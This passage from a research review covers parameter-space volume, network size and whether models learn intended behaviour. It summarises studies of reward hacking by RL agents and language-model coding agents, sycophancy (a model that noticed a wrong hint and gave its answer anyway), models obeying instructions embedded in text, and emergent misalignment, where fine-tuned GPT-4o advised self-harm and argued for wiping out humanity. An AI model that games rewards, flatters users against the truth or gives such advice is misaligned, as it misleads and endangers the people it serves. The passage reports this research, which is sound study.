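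Even the smallest of their networks has 75,958 parameters, and its number of settings has almost 23,000 digits. Pakman and colleagues estimated g with the Wang-Landau algorithm, a random walk through the settings that works as follows:

1. Start by assuming that g is the same for every pair (A, Q).
2. Flip a few randomly chosen parameters, usually three to nine, and measure the new pair (A′, Q′).
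3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), using the current estimates of g. Otherwise keep the old setting.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718, and record the visit.
5. When the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace f with its square root, clear the record of visits and continue until f is almost 1.

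The third step keeps the walk from staying only among common kinds of network. If the estimates put a thousand times as many settings at one pair as at another, the walk always accepts a move from the common pair to the rare one but accepts the reverse move only once in a thousand tries. Once the walk visits both pairs equally often, the size of this correction shows how much more common one is than the other.

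To save time, the researchers considered only networks that made at most five training errors and whose test accuracy fell within a range ten percentage points wide around the peak. They ran four or six walks at once on overlapping parts of this range and let the walks exchange settings. The longest run still took 645 hours.

### How the gap changes with data and width

The base network has one convolutional layer and a hidden layer of 64 units. The wider one has 128 hidden units and 151,862 parameters. The deeper one adds a second convolutional layer to the base and has 76,282 parameters. For comparison, Pakman and colleagues trained the same networks using a version of SGD that works with binary parameters. The table gives test accuracy in percent for the base and wider networks, and the gap in percentage points.

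| Images | Training examples | Base: random | Base: SGD | Gap | Wider: random | Wider: SGD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5 | 55.9 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 58.0 | 27.1 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6 | 78.3 | 11.7 | 68.7 | 83.6 | 14.9 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 6.7 | 77.1 | 87.3 | 10.2 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7 | 56.3 | 24.6 | 33.4 | 59.0 | 25.6 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1 | 69.4 | 7.3 | 62.0 | 76.9 | 14.9 |
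| Clothing | 600 | 67.3 | 75.7 | 8.4 | 68.1 | 79.8 | 11.7 |

SGD's advantage shrinks a lot between 30 and 300 examples in every case, including the deeper network, where it falls from about 17 points to about 6. Between 300 and 600 examples, the gap shrinks in three of the six cases and grows by about a point or less in the other three. SGD's results varied by several points from run to run, so these small changes may mean little.

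The density curves became narrower as the training set grew. Networks that fit 30 examples can differ considerably in test accuracy, while those that fit 600 differ less. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture's bias matters more as data accumulate. The close agreement that Mingard found between SGD and random sampling, using 10,000 images, fits this pattern.

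However, a gap in percentage points has to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. Pakman and colleagues also trained with full gradient descent, which uses every example at each step and did better than SGD on digits. With 30 digits, random sampling in the base network made 1.7 times as many errors as full gradient descent, and with 600 digits, 2.2 times as many. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. So it is still uncertain whether volume alone would match gradient training on larger datasets.

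Doubling the hidden layer improved random sampling by up to 2.4 points in five of the six comparisons and made almost no difference in the sixth. This differs from Peleg and Hein's result, but extra width didn't make a typical fitting network noticeably worse in either study. SGD gained more, 2.1 to 7.5 points. Full gradient descent gained only 0.5 to 3.2 points, so SGD's larger gain may depend on small batches. These networks are tiny and have binary parameters, and Pakman and colleagues don't present them as models of large-scale training.

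### A guarantee that weakens with size

In October 2026, Madhow and Wang, in *Deep lifts*, proved a result about guess and check for ReLU networks with continuous weights. Suppose a small network with width w and depth d can reproduce the correct answers. A larger network with width W and depth D is then drawn uniformly at random from those that fit n training examples. With high probability, its error rate on new inputs from the same distribution is at most about

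wdWD/n

apart from constants and logarithms. The number of weights in the large network grows as W²D, so this bound grows more slowly than the network does.

The proof shows that the small network can be built into the large one in a great many ways. A rough count explains the dependence on W. In each layer, w units must carry out the small network's computation, and each of them must ignore the irrelevant units in the layer before. This restricts about wW weights per layer, or wWD in total, and leaves the others free. With w = 10, W = 1,000 and D = 10, about 100,000 of roughly 10 million weights are restricted. Doubling W doubles the number of restricted weights to about 200,000, so the guarantee needs about twice as many examples, even though those weights are a smaller share of the new total of roughly 40 million.

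Extra space in the computer-memory example has no effect because the computer never reads it, but extra units in a network can interfere with the useful ones unless something keeps them apart. The theorem gives only an upper limit on error. A large network may have many other ways to compute the right answers, for example by spreading the computation over more units, and the experiments showed no such penalty for width.

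Madhow and Wang also cover training sets with some wrong labels, which the network must fit too. With m wrong labels, the bound increases by about Wmd/n. A random network that fits some noise therefore isn't necessarily wrong everywhere, but the guarantee again gets weaker with width.

### Specialists around the weights of large models

Post-training of a language model starts from pretrained weights rather than random ones, so the volumes that matter at this stage are those near the pretrained weights. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) sampled this neighbourhood by adding a small random number to every weight and testing the altered model. They define the solution density as the probability that such a change improves the score on a task by at least a chosen margin.

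In the Qwen2.5 family, this density rose steadily with model size, from half a billion parameters to 32 billion. Small models tended to be at local peaks, where most changes reduced accuracy. Large models had many better settings nearby, which Gan and Isola call a thicket, and on some tasks most random changes improved accuracy.

The improved models were mostly specialists, and a change that helped a lot with one task often made the model worse at others. Gan and Isola measured this by ranking 500 altered models on each of seven tasks and subtracting the average correlation between the rankings from 1. A result near 0 means that the same models do well on every task, while one near 1 means that success at one task barely predicts success at another. This measure of specialisation also rose with model size.

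They then used the thicket for training by trying thousands of random changes, keeping the 50 models that did best on a small training set and combining their answers by vote. For models of up to 8 billion parameters, this mostly matched or beat standard post-training methods with the same training compute. But some of the improvement was superficial. On a set of school mathematics problems, 19.0 percentage points of the final accuracy came from problems the original model had answered correctly but in the wrong format, and 12.3 points from problems it had got wrong.

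The method did not improve a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters, and it failed without pretraining. Size may not be the only cause, since Gan and Isola now write that specialists are rare in "smaller or insufficiently trained models". In a toy version, a network that had learned to continue several kinds of curve had a thicket around it, but one that had learned only straight lines did not. Gan and Isola don't know whether variety in the training data is also the main cause in language models.

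The result bears on intended behaviour because, if many nearby weight settings improve the score, the score alone doesn't determine which of them post-training will select, and they may behave differently on other inputs. Gan and Isola suggest there could be thickets of personalities as well as skills. They measured only task scores, so it remains unknown whether intended or unintended variants become dense faster as models grow.

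### Does a larger network hold more lottery tickets?

In 2019, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed another explanation for why size helps. They found that a large network contains a small subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone from its original starting values. They called this subnetwork a winning ticket and conjectured that large networks are easier to train because they contain more possible tickets. Their conjecture is like Schütz's argument that a larger universe has more places for an improbable state to occur.

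Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026), in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, accept the discovery but reject this explanation. They trained networks with four hidden units to imitate another network of the same size and kept the starting values that led to almost perfect imitation. They added a fifth unit with random starting values to each of these winning tickets. If a winning ticket were enough, every enlarged network should have succeeded, but only about 65% did.

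They also tested how the chance of failure falls with width. A network with eight hidden units contains 70 groups of four. If each group had an independent 90% chance of failing, all 70 would fail about once in 1,600 runs. In the experiments, failures became rarer with width, but far more slowly than this kind of calculation predicts. The groups aren't independent, because they share units and because every unit affects the error signal that the others learn from.

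Their own explanation is that extra units give gradient descent new directions to move in. A small network can get stuck where every available change raises the loss, but in a larger network, one of the new directions may lower the loss from the same point. Bad stopping points also become rare relative to good ones as width grows.

"Good" here means a low training loss, so this explains why large networks can fit their data, but not which mechanism they use. The critique weakens one argument for expecting more unintended mechanisms in larger networks. A larger network may have more places for such a mechanism to form, but each place isn't a separate chance of success, because the rest of the network can disrupt the mechanism during training.

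### Volume on other kinds of input

All the tests of the volume hypothesis score networks on data similar to their training data, so they don't show whether the networks would behave as intended on other data. Pakman and colleagues similarly note that "generalising well" depends on which new inputs one chooses, so it isn't a property of the training set. They therefore think volume is a poor basic explanation of generalisation, and they treat volume as a consequence of simplicity bias.

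In the three-bit example, all the random settings of the single unit that fit the training data are right on inputs like those in training. If the designers wanted the unit to copy bit 1, only the 31.5% of these settings that do so are always right on the other inputs. The most common answer on each of those other inputs is 1, because OR and one of the two copying functions both output 1. A prediction based on volume is therefore definite out of distribution, but it isn't the answer the designers wanted on 010 or 011.

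Algorithmic information theory, the study of description length, is one way to generalise this kind of calculation. As Pakman and colleagues explain, if a random guess matches the target function with probability p, guess and check needs about 1/p guesses, so it behaves like a learner that chooses among 1/p functions. Under the idealised prior, p is about 2^(−30) for a target of 30 bits. With 600 examples, the bound from classical learning theory then limits the error to about 4% with 95% confidence. Like the other bounds, this one covers only inputs that resemble the training data. For other inputs, the theory gives only the relative weights of the mechanisms that fit the training data.

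Singular learning theory replaces description length with the local learning coefficient, λ, which researchers can estimate around a trained network. A commenter on beren's *Thoughts on loss landscapes and why deep learning works* explains that much of the theory concerns how the volume of parameter space changes with the loss one tolerates. Near a solution, the volume with a loss less than ε above the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ.

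For example, suppose a model has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings with a loss below ε form a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is instead w₁², and w₂ can take any value from −1 to 1, the settings with a loss below ε form a strip with area 4√ε, so λ is 1/2. Dividing ε by 100 divides the disc's area by 100 but the strip's area by only 10. Adding training data has a similar effect, so it can favour a solution with a lower λ over another that fits equally well.

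Estimating λ could in principle predict behaviour out of distribution from training data alone. Researchers could estimate λ for "go to the coin" and for "go right" on the original CoinRun levels, predict which one training favours, and move the coin to check. The prediction would still depend on whether SGD finds each solution about as often as its volume implies, and Peleg and Hein found that with few training examples it doesn't.

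Another option is to measure volume by behaviour. According to a comment in a discussion of Scherlis and Belrose's method, the method uses the expected difference between two networks' output probabilities, and measuring volumes at different cutoffs is more or less equivalent to measuring λ. Such a measure could also be applied to inputs unlike those in training, to estimate how much of the volume that preserves a network's behaviour on training inputs also preserves it on unusual ones. If that share is small, the training data leave the network's behaviour on unusual inputs largely undetermined.

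*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks sampled for high entropy with networks trained using AdamW on modular arithmetic, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. Both kinds seemed to generalise well at first. After they were made to memorise new, noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the others fell to about 75%. This shows that networks with similar test scores can differ in how well they retain a task through further training, but the experiment didn't test how they respond to unfamiliar inputs.

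## 2022–2026: how intended behaviour changes as language models grow

Guess and check can't work on a large language model, so nobody knows how a typical network that fits the same training text would behave. But researchers can compare trained models of different sizes and see which ones do what their designers want.

The more two models differ in other ways, the less a comparison between them reveals about the effect of size. The best evidence comes from a family of models that one developer trained at several sizes, in largely the same way and on largely the same data. Even then, the developer may have trained the larger models on more text, or trained the smaller ones partly on the larger ones' outputs. Comparisons between successive products are much weaker evidence, because the products usually differ in data and training as well as size. System cards, the reports that laboratories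 publish with new models, describe how one product behaves, at best alongside its predecessor, and the leading companies mostly don't disclose parameter counts.

### Larger networks and a flawed reward

One of the cleanest experiments used small reinforcement-learning agents instead of language models. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on proxy rewards, which only approximate what the designers want. They kept the environment and the proxy fixed and varied the networks' width and depth, so that the largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. They then scored each agent with a "true" reward that it never received in training.

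In one environment, the agent controls cars that need to join a motorway. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop their own cars before the motorway so that the other traffic didn't have to slow down.

A made-up example shows how this can raise the average speed and lengthen the average journey time. Suppose 20 cars are driving along a 1,200-metre stretch and another car is about to join them. If it merges, the 20 cars travel at 25 metres per second and the new one at 20. If it stops, the 20 cars travel at 30 metres per second and the stopped car takes ten minutes to get through.

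| | Average speed | Average journey |
|---|---|---|
| The car merges | 24.8 m/s | 48.6 s |
| The car stops | 28.6 m/s | 66.7 s |

Pan and colleagues tested nine proxy rewards in four environments. With five of the proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and with four of those five it fell suddenly at a particular size. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted these sudden drops. The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most cases, so a proxy that usually agrees with the true reward can still fail under a stronger optimiser.

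Larger networks didn't always do worse. In the video game Riverraid, one proxy rewarded networks for keeping a plane alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints.

Some of the failures also depend on what the researchers counted as the true reward. In a simulated epidemic, the larger network imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This counts as a failure because the true reward, unlike the proxy, included a political penalty for restricting people before there were visible signs of infection.

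Unlike in CoinRun, the reward here favoured the unwanted behaviour, and a network that was better at earning it moved further from what the designers wanted. This explanation does not involve a simplicity bias, so choosing carefully between mechanisms that fit the reward would not have helped.

### Tasks on which larger language models do worse

Pretraining can also reward the wrong thing, because predicting what people write is not the same as answering correctly. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they get better at predicting text. The organisers gave prizes to 11 of the 99 submissions. They also tested private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that a task couldn't win by exploiting the quirks of one public model series. People found the winning tasks easy,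 and hired checkers agreed with at least 98% of the answers in each.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes. One is that larger models rely more on memorised text. When asked for a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", they are more likely than smaller models to finish with "fonder". Another cause is that larger models imitate human mistakes more closely, including common errors of logic.

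A third cause is a "distractor", an easier task that resembles the real one. Small models guess when asked what a beagle is not, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Larger models associate "beagle" with "dog" but ignore the "not", so they do worse than chance.

The fourth cause, misleading examples, is closest to the problem of two rules that fit the same data. In Hindsight Neglect, the prompt describes ten bets and says whether each was a good decision. Every good bet won and every bad one lost, so "judge by the odds" and "judge by the result" both fit all ten. The model then has to judge a bet that the player won, despite a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. The expected result was a loss of $46.70, so taking the bet was a mistake.

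Small models scored at chance on this task too. Accuracy fell below chance at around 10²² training operations, as models became able to pick up the wrong rule. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again in GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% in GPT-4. McKenzie and colleagues are unsure whether GPT-4 belongs to the same series as the earlier models, so the jump may not be due to size.

The contest can't show how common inverse scaling is, because the organisers selected tasks that showed it. They awarded no first or second prizes, partly because many of the tasks didn't clearly demonstrate that failure would matter in practice.

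### Trends that reverse

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, which had 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. As the models grew, performance fell on four tasks, rose on one, and fell and then rose on the other six.

Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models are good enough to do the distractor task, while the largest can ignore it and do the real one. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it. If a model does the real task on a fraction t of two-option questions, does the distractor task on a fraction d, and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is t + (1 − t − d)/2. A small model with t = d = 0 scores 50%, a medium one with t = 0 and d = 0.6 scores 20%, and a large one with t = 0.7 and d = 0.1 scores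 80%.

On several tasks with a U-shaped curve, the largest model was still no better than the smallest. GPT-4 later did well on some of the tasks, including the one about logical errors, but on the task with altered quotations it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

Performance can also improve with scale and then get worse. In one task, the prompt tells the model to copy or capitalise sentences and to ignore any instructions inside them. Models improved up to about 10²¹ training operations, then got worse as they began to obey the embedded instructions. Among the larger models, some of those given extra training to follow instructions did worst.

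These curves don't isolate the number of parameters. McKenzie and colleagues call a model "larger" if it used more training compute, whether that went into parameters or text, so Chinchilla counts as slightly larger than Gopher although it has fewer parameters. The lower end of the PaLM curve has a similar problem, because the smallest model saw about a twentieth as much text as the largest. Google trained the 1-billion-parameter model on 40 billion tokens, while the compute figure for the 540-billion-parameter model implies about 780 billion, assuming the usual six operations per parameter per token.

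Adding one worked example to the prompt changed the trend on all four tasks where PaLM had kept getting worse as it grew. Three of the trends became U-shaped and one became flat, and the largest model improved on all four tasks. This resembles the earlier calculation, in which a larger network did better once a new example had ruled out the unintended mechanism, although a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters.

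Researchers still find inverse scaling in newer models. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found 115 benchmark problems on which larger Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models did worse than smaller ones. These problems made up 3.9–11.3% of each benchmark. Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters scored 48–68% on them, and those with 70 billion or more scored 41–54%. The larger models did better than the smaller ones when they all had to answer briefly, so the larger models may have been able to solve these problems.

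The problems were chosen because larger models fail on them, which guarantees a large gap, so the small share of each benchmark they make up is more informative than the gap's size. Meta's 13-billion and 405-billion-parameter Llama models also come from different generations, so they differ in more than size.

### Agreeing with the user

A model is sycophantic if it tells users what they seem to want to hear. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's opinion back. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) tested the PaLM family on their questions about politics, philosophy and language research. Most of these questions have no agreed answer, so a model behaves as intended if the user's view does not affect its reply. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters, and by another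 10.0% from 62 billion to 540 billion. Training the models to follow instructions increased it at every size.

One possible explanation is that a larger model is better at working out a speaker's views from context, which helps it predict what that speaker will write next. If so, sycophancy would start in pretraining. But nostalgebraist argued in the title of a 2023 LessWrong post, cited in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), that "OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size". Base models have had only pretraining, so if the post is right, the trend with size isn't a general result of predicting text.

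Some newer tests show the opposite trend. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), larger models held their position for more turns when a user kept disagreeing, and changed sides less often. Base models usually resisted better than instruction-trained ones, which again suggests post-training matters.

*SycoPhantasy* (2026) asked small models that process both images and text to score pictures of fantasy characters. Larger models were much less sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.96 between the sycophancy rate and the logarithm of parameter count. However, the reported significance level implies only six models, and they came from different families, so better training data in one family could explain much of the correlation.

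*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) found the reverse on hard arithmetic problems that came with a wrong hint. Stronger models sometimes followed the hint on these problems. GPT-3.5 never did, although it followed hints on easier problems 24–32% of the time. The paper's explanation is that a model needs some ability to build a plausible argument for a wrong answer, which GPT-3.5 lacked on the hard problems. In eight failures, a frontier model worked out the right answer, noted that the hint was wrong, and gave the hint's answer anyway. Lack of knowledge can't explain those failures. However, the paper compares different products, so it doesn't isolate the effect of size.

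The studies also differ in what behaviour they count as intended. Repeating a user's political opinion, giving up a position under pressure and accepting a false hint all count as sycophancy, but they need different abilities. Larger models might improve on one while getting worse on another, so there may be no single trend.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Larger models can be better at a task than the people or systems that label their training data. Such a model could copy the labellers' mistakes, like the human simulator, or use its own knowledge to do what the labellers were trying to do.

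To study this, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human teacher with a small language model. They trained the small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels. Their measure is the "performance gap recovered":

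(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the same large model scores 90% when trained on correct labels, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only copied its teacher would recover none of it.

The models came from one series at OpenAI. They shared a general architecture and a pretraining dataset, and the largest had used about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. Students almost always beat their teachers, but the effect of size depended on the task:

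- On 22 sets of language questions, larger students recovered more of the gap, often over half for the largest.
- On chess puzzles, larger students recovered less.
- On predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth, whatever their size.

A falling share doesn't necessarily mean worse behaviour, because accuracy with correct labels also rises with size. Suppose a teacher scores 40%, and a student scores 50% when trained on the teacher's labels and 60% when trained on correct ones. The student has recovered half the gap. A larger student that scores 52% but could have scored 80% has recovered only 30% of its gap, although it makes fewer mistakes. The share measures how much of a model's ability the training brings out. In the chess experiment, accuracy levelled off as the students grew, so most of the extra ability went unused.

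Burns and colleagues also found that larger students agreed with the teacher's wrong answers less often than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to learn them. Christiano and colleagues' argument about translation implies that this trend should eventually reverse, but it didn't over this range of sizes.

There are two reasons not to rely on this too much. A large model has probably never learned to represent a small model's mistakes, but it has learned a great deal about how people think, so it may copy human mistakes much more easily. The pretraining text also contains human answers to similar questions, which may make the right behaviour easier to bring out than on a task beyond human ability.

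Longer training made copying worse when the student was much larger than the teacher. Accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the examples once. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have increased the share recovered by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires the correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports this with theory and warns that too much training makes the student fit the teacher's errors. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

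The training method can matter as much as size. Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards a student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it made small students slightly worse. Training a series of students, each slightly larger than the last and learning from the one before, helped on chess but gave only small gains on language questions and none on preferences.

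### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele and colleagues measured how error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that varies from run to run, changes with size. In one version of the calculation, y is a list with 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, f is the model's answer on one run in the same form, and f̂ is the average of f over all runs. Then

average of ‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̂‖² + average of ‖f̂ − f‖²

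The left side is the total error. The terms on the right are the squared bias, which is the consistent part, and the variance, which is the inconsistent part.

If a model answers a two-option question correctly on seven runs out of ten, each wrong run has an error of 1² + 1² = 2, so the average error is 0.6. The average answer is (0.7, 0.3), which differs from the correct (1, 0) by 0.3 in both places, so the squared bias is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. The remaining 0.42 is variance, and the error-incoherence is 0.42/0.6, or 70%. For any single two-option question, error-incoherence equals the share of runs that the model gets right, as long as it makes some mistakes.

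Error-incoherence across several questions can therefore rise or fall as a model improves. The table gives made-up results for ten easy and ten hard questions, each with two options.

| Questions and model | Total error | Consistent part | Inconsistent part | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, small model: right on 70% of runs for every question | 6 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 70% |
| Easy, large model: always right on nine, always wrong on one | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
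| Hard, small model: always wrong | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Hard, large model: right on half of runs for every question | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |

The large model makes fewer errors on both the easy and the hard questions. Its remaining errors on the easy questions are persistent, while on the hard ones it has started to find the right answers but can't do so reliably.

Hägele and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Qwen3 family, at sizes up to 32 billion parameters. They asked each question at least 30 times and estimated its difficulty from the length of the largest model's reasoning. Larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models behaved similarly, as did Llama 3 models except on the hardest questions in one of the two benchmarks.

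Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did. When a model reasoned for longer than usual on a question, its errors were much less consistent, although its accuracy was about the same. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy too. Averaging E answers reduces inconsistent errors by dividing the variance by E, but it leaves the bias unchanged.

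In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl. As the networks increased in size from 47,000 to 5 million parameters, the bias fell much faster than the variance. The researchers conclude that larger networks learn the correct goal faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. But the training examples all led to one goal, so there was no simpler wrong goal for the networks to learn instead.

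From this they predict that advanced systems will fail more through unpredictable accidents than through consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their tests support this only for tasks where the training objective was about right. They split bias into how far the model's average behaviour is from the training objective and how far that objective is from what the designers intended. They expect more capable models to have less variance and less of the first kind of bias, but not less of the second, so a flawed objective would cause most of the remaining error. Their tests would also find neither bias nor variance in a model that behaves well when tested and badly elsewhere.

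### Reward hacking in recent language models

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest to repeating Pan's experiment with language models. It used the same set-up to train Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions. A weak language model graded their answers against a list of criteria, and a panel of other models served as the reference.

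At the first checkpoint, the panel rejected about 39% of the criteria for which a model had newly gained credit. By the end of training, this share had risen by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes. The panel gave the larger models higher scores, so size improved the answers without changing how much of the new credit was undeserved. By contrast, larger networks often exploited the reward more in Pan's experiments, which covered a far wider range of sizes.

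*HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers in which one was good and the other had been altered to exploit common weaknesses. The models rated the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. A 20-billion-parameter model did worse than models with 3 and 8 billion parameters in most categories. These models came from different families, so the result shows only that differences in training can outweigh a large difference in size.

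For coding agents, *SpecBench* (2026) measured a "reward hacking gap" that ordinary validation scores do not show. More capable models had smaller gaps, but the study measured capability by a general-knowledge test, not by model size. The gap grew with program length, by about 27 percentage points among the worst tenth of runs for every tenfold increase in lines of code. If developers give more capable models longer tasks, the two effects work against each other.

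Current models still often take shortcuts. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave AI agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them, such as near-copies of the test data, and found reward hacking in more than half of runs. Telling the agents to keep their results valid lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points on average, and DeepSeek V4 Pro reward-hacked more often after being told. The study covers recent models under one set of conditions and doesn't break down the results by model size.

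### The studies compared

The table puts first the comparisons that come closest to changing size alone.

| Study | What grew | What else differed | Intended behaviour | Direction with growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Parameters of small agents | Nothing in the task or reward | High true reward | Worse for five of nine proxies |
| *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | Qwen2.5, 7 to 32 billion parameters | Little: same family and training set-up | Earning credit only for criteria actually met | No clear change |
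| Burns and colleagues | Compute used for the student | Little: shared architecture and data | Right answers despite a weak teacher | Share of gap recovered rose on language, fell on chess, stayed low on preferences |
| Hägele and colleagues | Qwen3, up to 32 billion parameters | Possibly details of training | Right answers | Fewer errors; those left were more consistent on easy questions, less on the hardest |
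| *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* | PaLM, 8 to 540 billion parameters | Possibly details of training | Not repeating the user's opinion | Worse |
| Wei and colleagues | PaLM, 1 to 540 billion parameters | Smallest model saw far less text | Doing the task in the prompt | Six tasks worse then better, four worse, one better |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Training compute in several series | Parameters and text both varied | Doing the task in the prompt | Mostly worse, on tasks chosen for this |
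| *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* | Parameters in four families | Some families mix generations | Right answers | Worse, on problems chosen for this |
| *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* | Model size | Several families | Holding a position under pressure | Better |
| *SycoPhantasy* | Parameters of six small models | Different families | Scores based on the picture | Better |
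| *HARVE* | Reward models, 0.6 to 20 billion parameters | Different families | Preferring the good answer | No consistent trend |
| *SpecBench* | General capability | Different products | Code that does what was asked | Better, but worse on longer tasks |
| *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* | Strength of the product | Different products | Ignoring a wrong hint | Worse on hard problems |

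## 2025–2026: fine-tuning experiments that compare narrow and broad lessons

Comparing models of different sizes shows whether behaviour improves with scale, but it rarely shows which of two lessons was easier for a network to learn. Fine-tuning experiments, which train an existing model a little further on a small, specialised dataset, give better evidence on this. Researchers can choose data that fit both a narrow lesson and a broad one, then ask the model questions whose answers depend on which lesson it learned.

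### From insecure code to bad behaviour in general

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 ordinary programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. These examples fit both the lesson "write insecure code" and the lesson "behave badly whatever the request".

They then asked the models about subjects other than programming. The fine-tuned GPT-4o sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or argued for wiping out humanity (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which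 excluded gibberish.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that about 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, compared with about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The rate for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model, was 4.7%. The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 preregistered questions.

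*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear in two controls, where the researchers trained on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational material. Insecure code therefore produces the effect only when it comes without an innocent reason for writing it.

Edward Turner and colleagues soon produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. These datasets usually produce more misalignment than insecure code does.

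### Why a model learns more than the data require

Anna Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why training arrives at the broad solution when the narrow one would also fit. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that Soligo's team found the broad solution much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. Efficiency is the loss a solution reaches for a given size of weight change, and stability is how little the loss rises when the weights are disturbed.

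Both measures are related to volume, but only to the volume near the pretrained weights. Suppose we place a bell curve over the possible settings, centred on the pretrained model, with standard deviation s for each weight. The density at distance r is then proportional to exp(−r²/2s²). With s = 0.1, a lesson that needs a change of length 1.2 has a density about 3.6 billion times lower than one that needs a change of length 1. With s = 1, the factor is only about 1.2. The result therefore depends heavily on how far training can easily move the weights.

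Stability determines how much space surrounds each solution. If the loss stays low over twice the distance in each of 40 directions, the low-loss region is 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times larger. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) traces this idea to a definition of flatness as the size of the connected low-loss region around a solution. *Patterning* (2026) uses the local learning coefficient for the same purpose.

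Both measures are closer to the length of a description of the weight change, given the pretrained model, than to the length of the shortest program. For example, if pretraining has left a "harmful answers" setting that takes 10 bits to switch on, and restricting it to programming takes 8 more, the idealised prior favours the broad lesson by 2⁸, or 256 to 1.

Some evidence suggests that pretrained models do contain such a setting. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers added a fixed pattern of internal values, called a direction, to a model's activity while it answered questions. At one strength, 45% of the answers were misaligned and 98% were coherent. A random direction of the same size produced no misaligned answers. At a somewhat higher strength, the original direction made almost all the answers incoherent.

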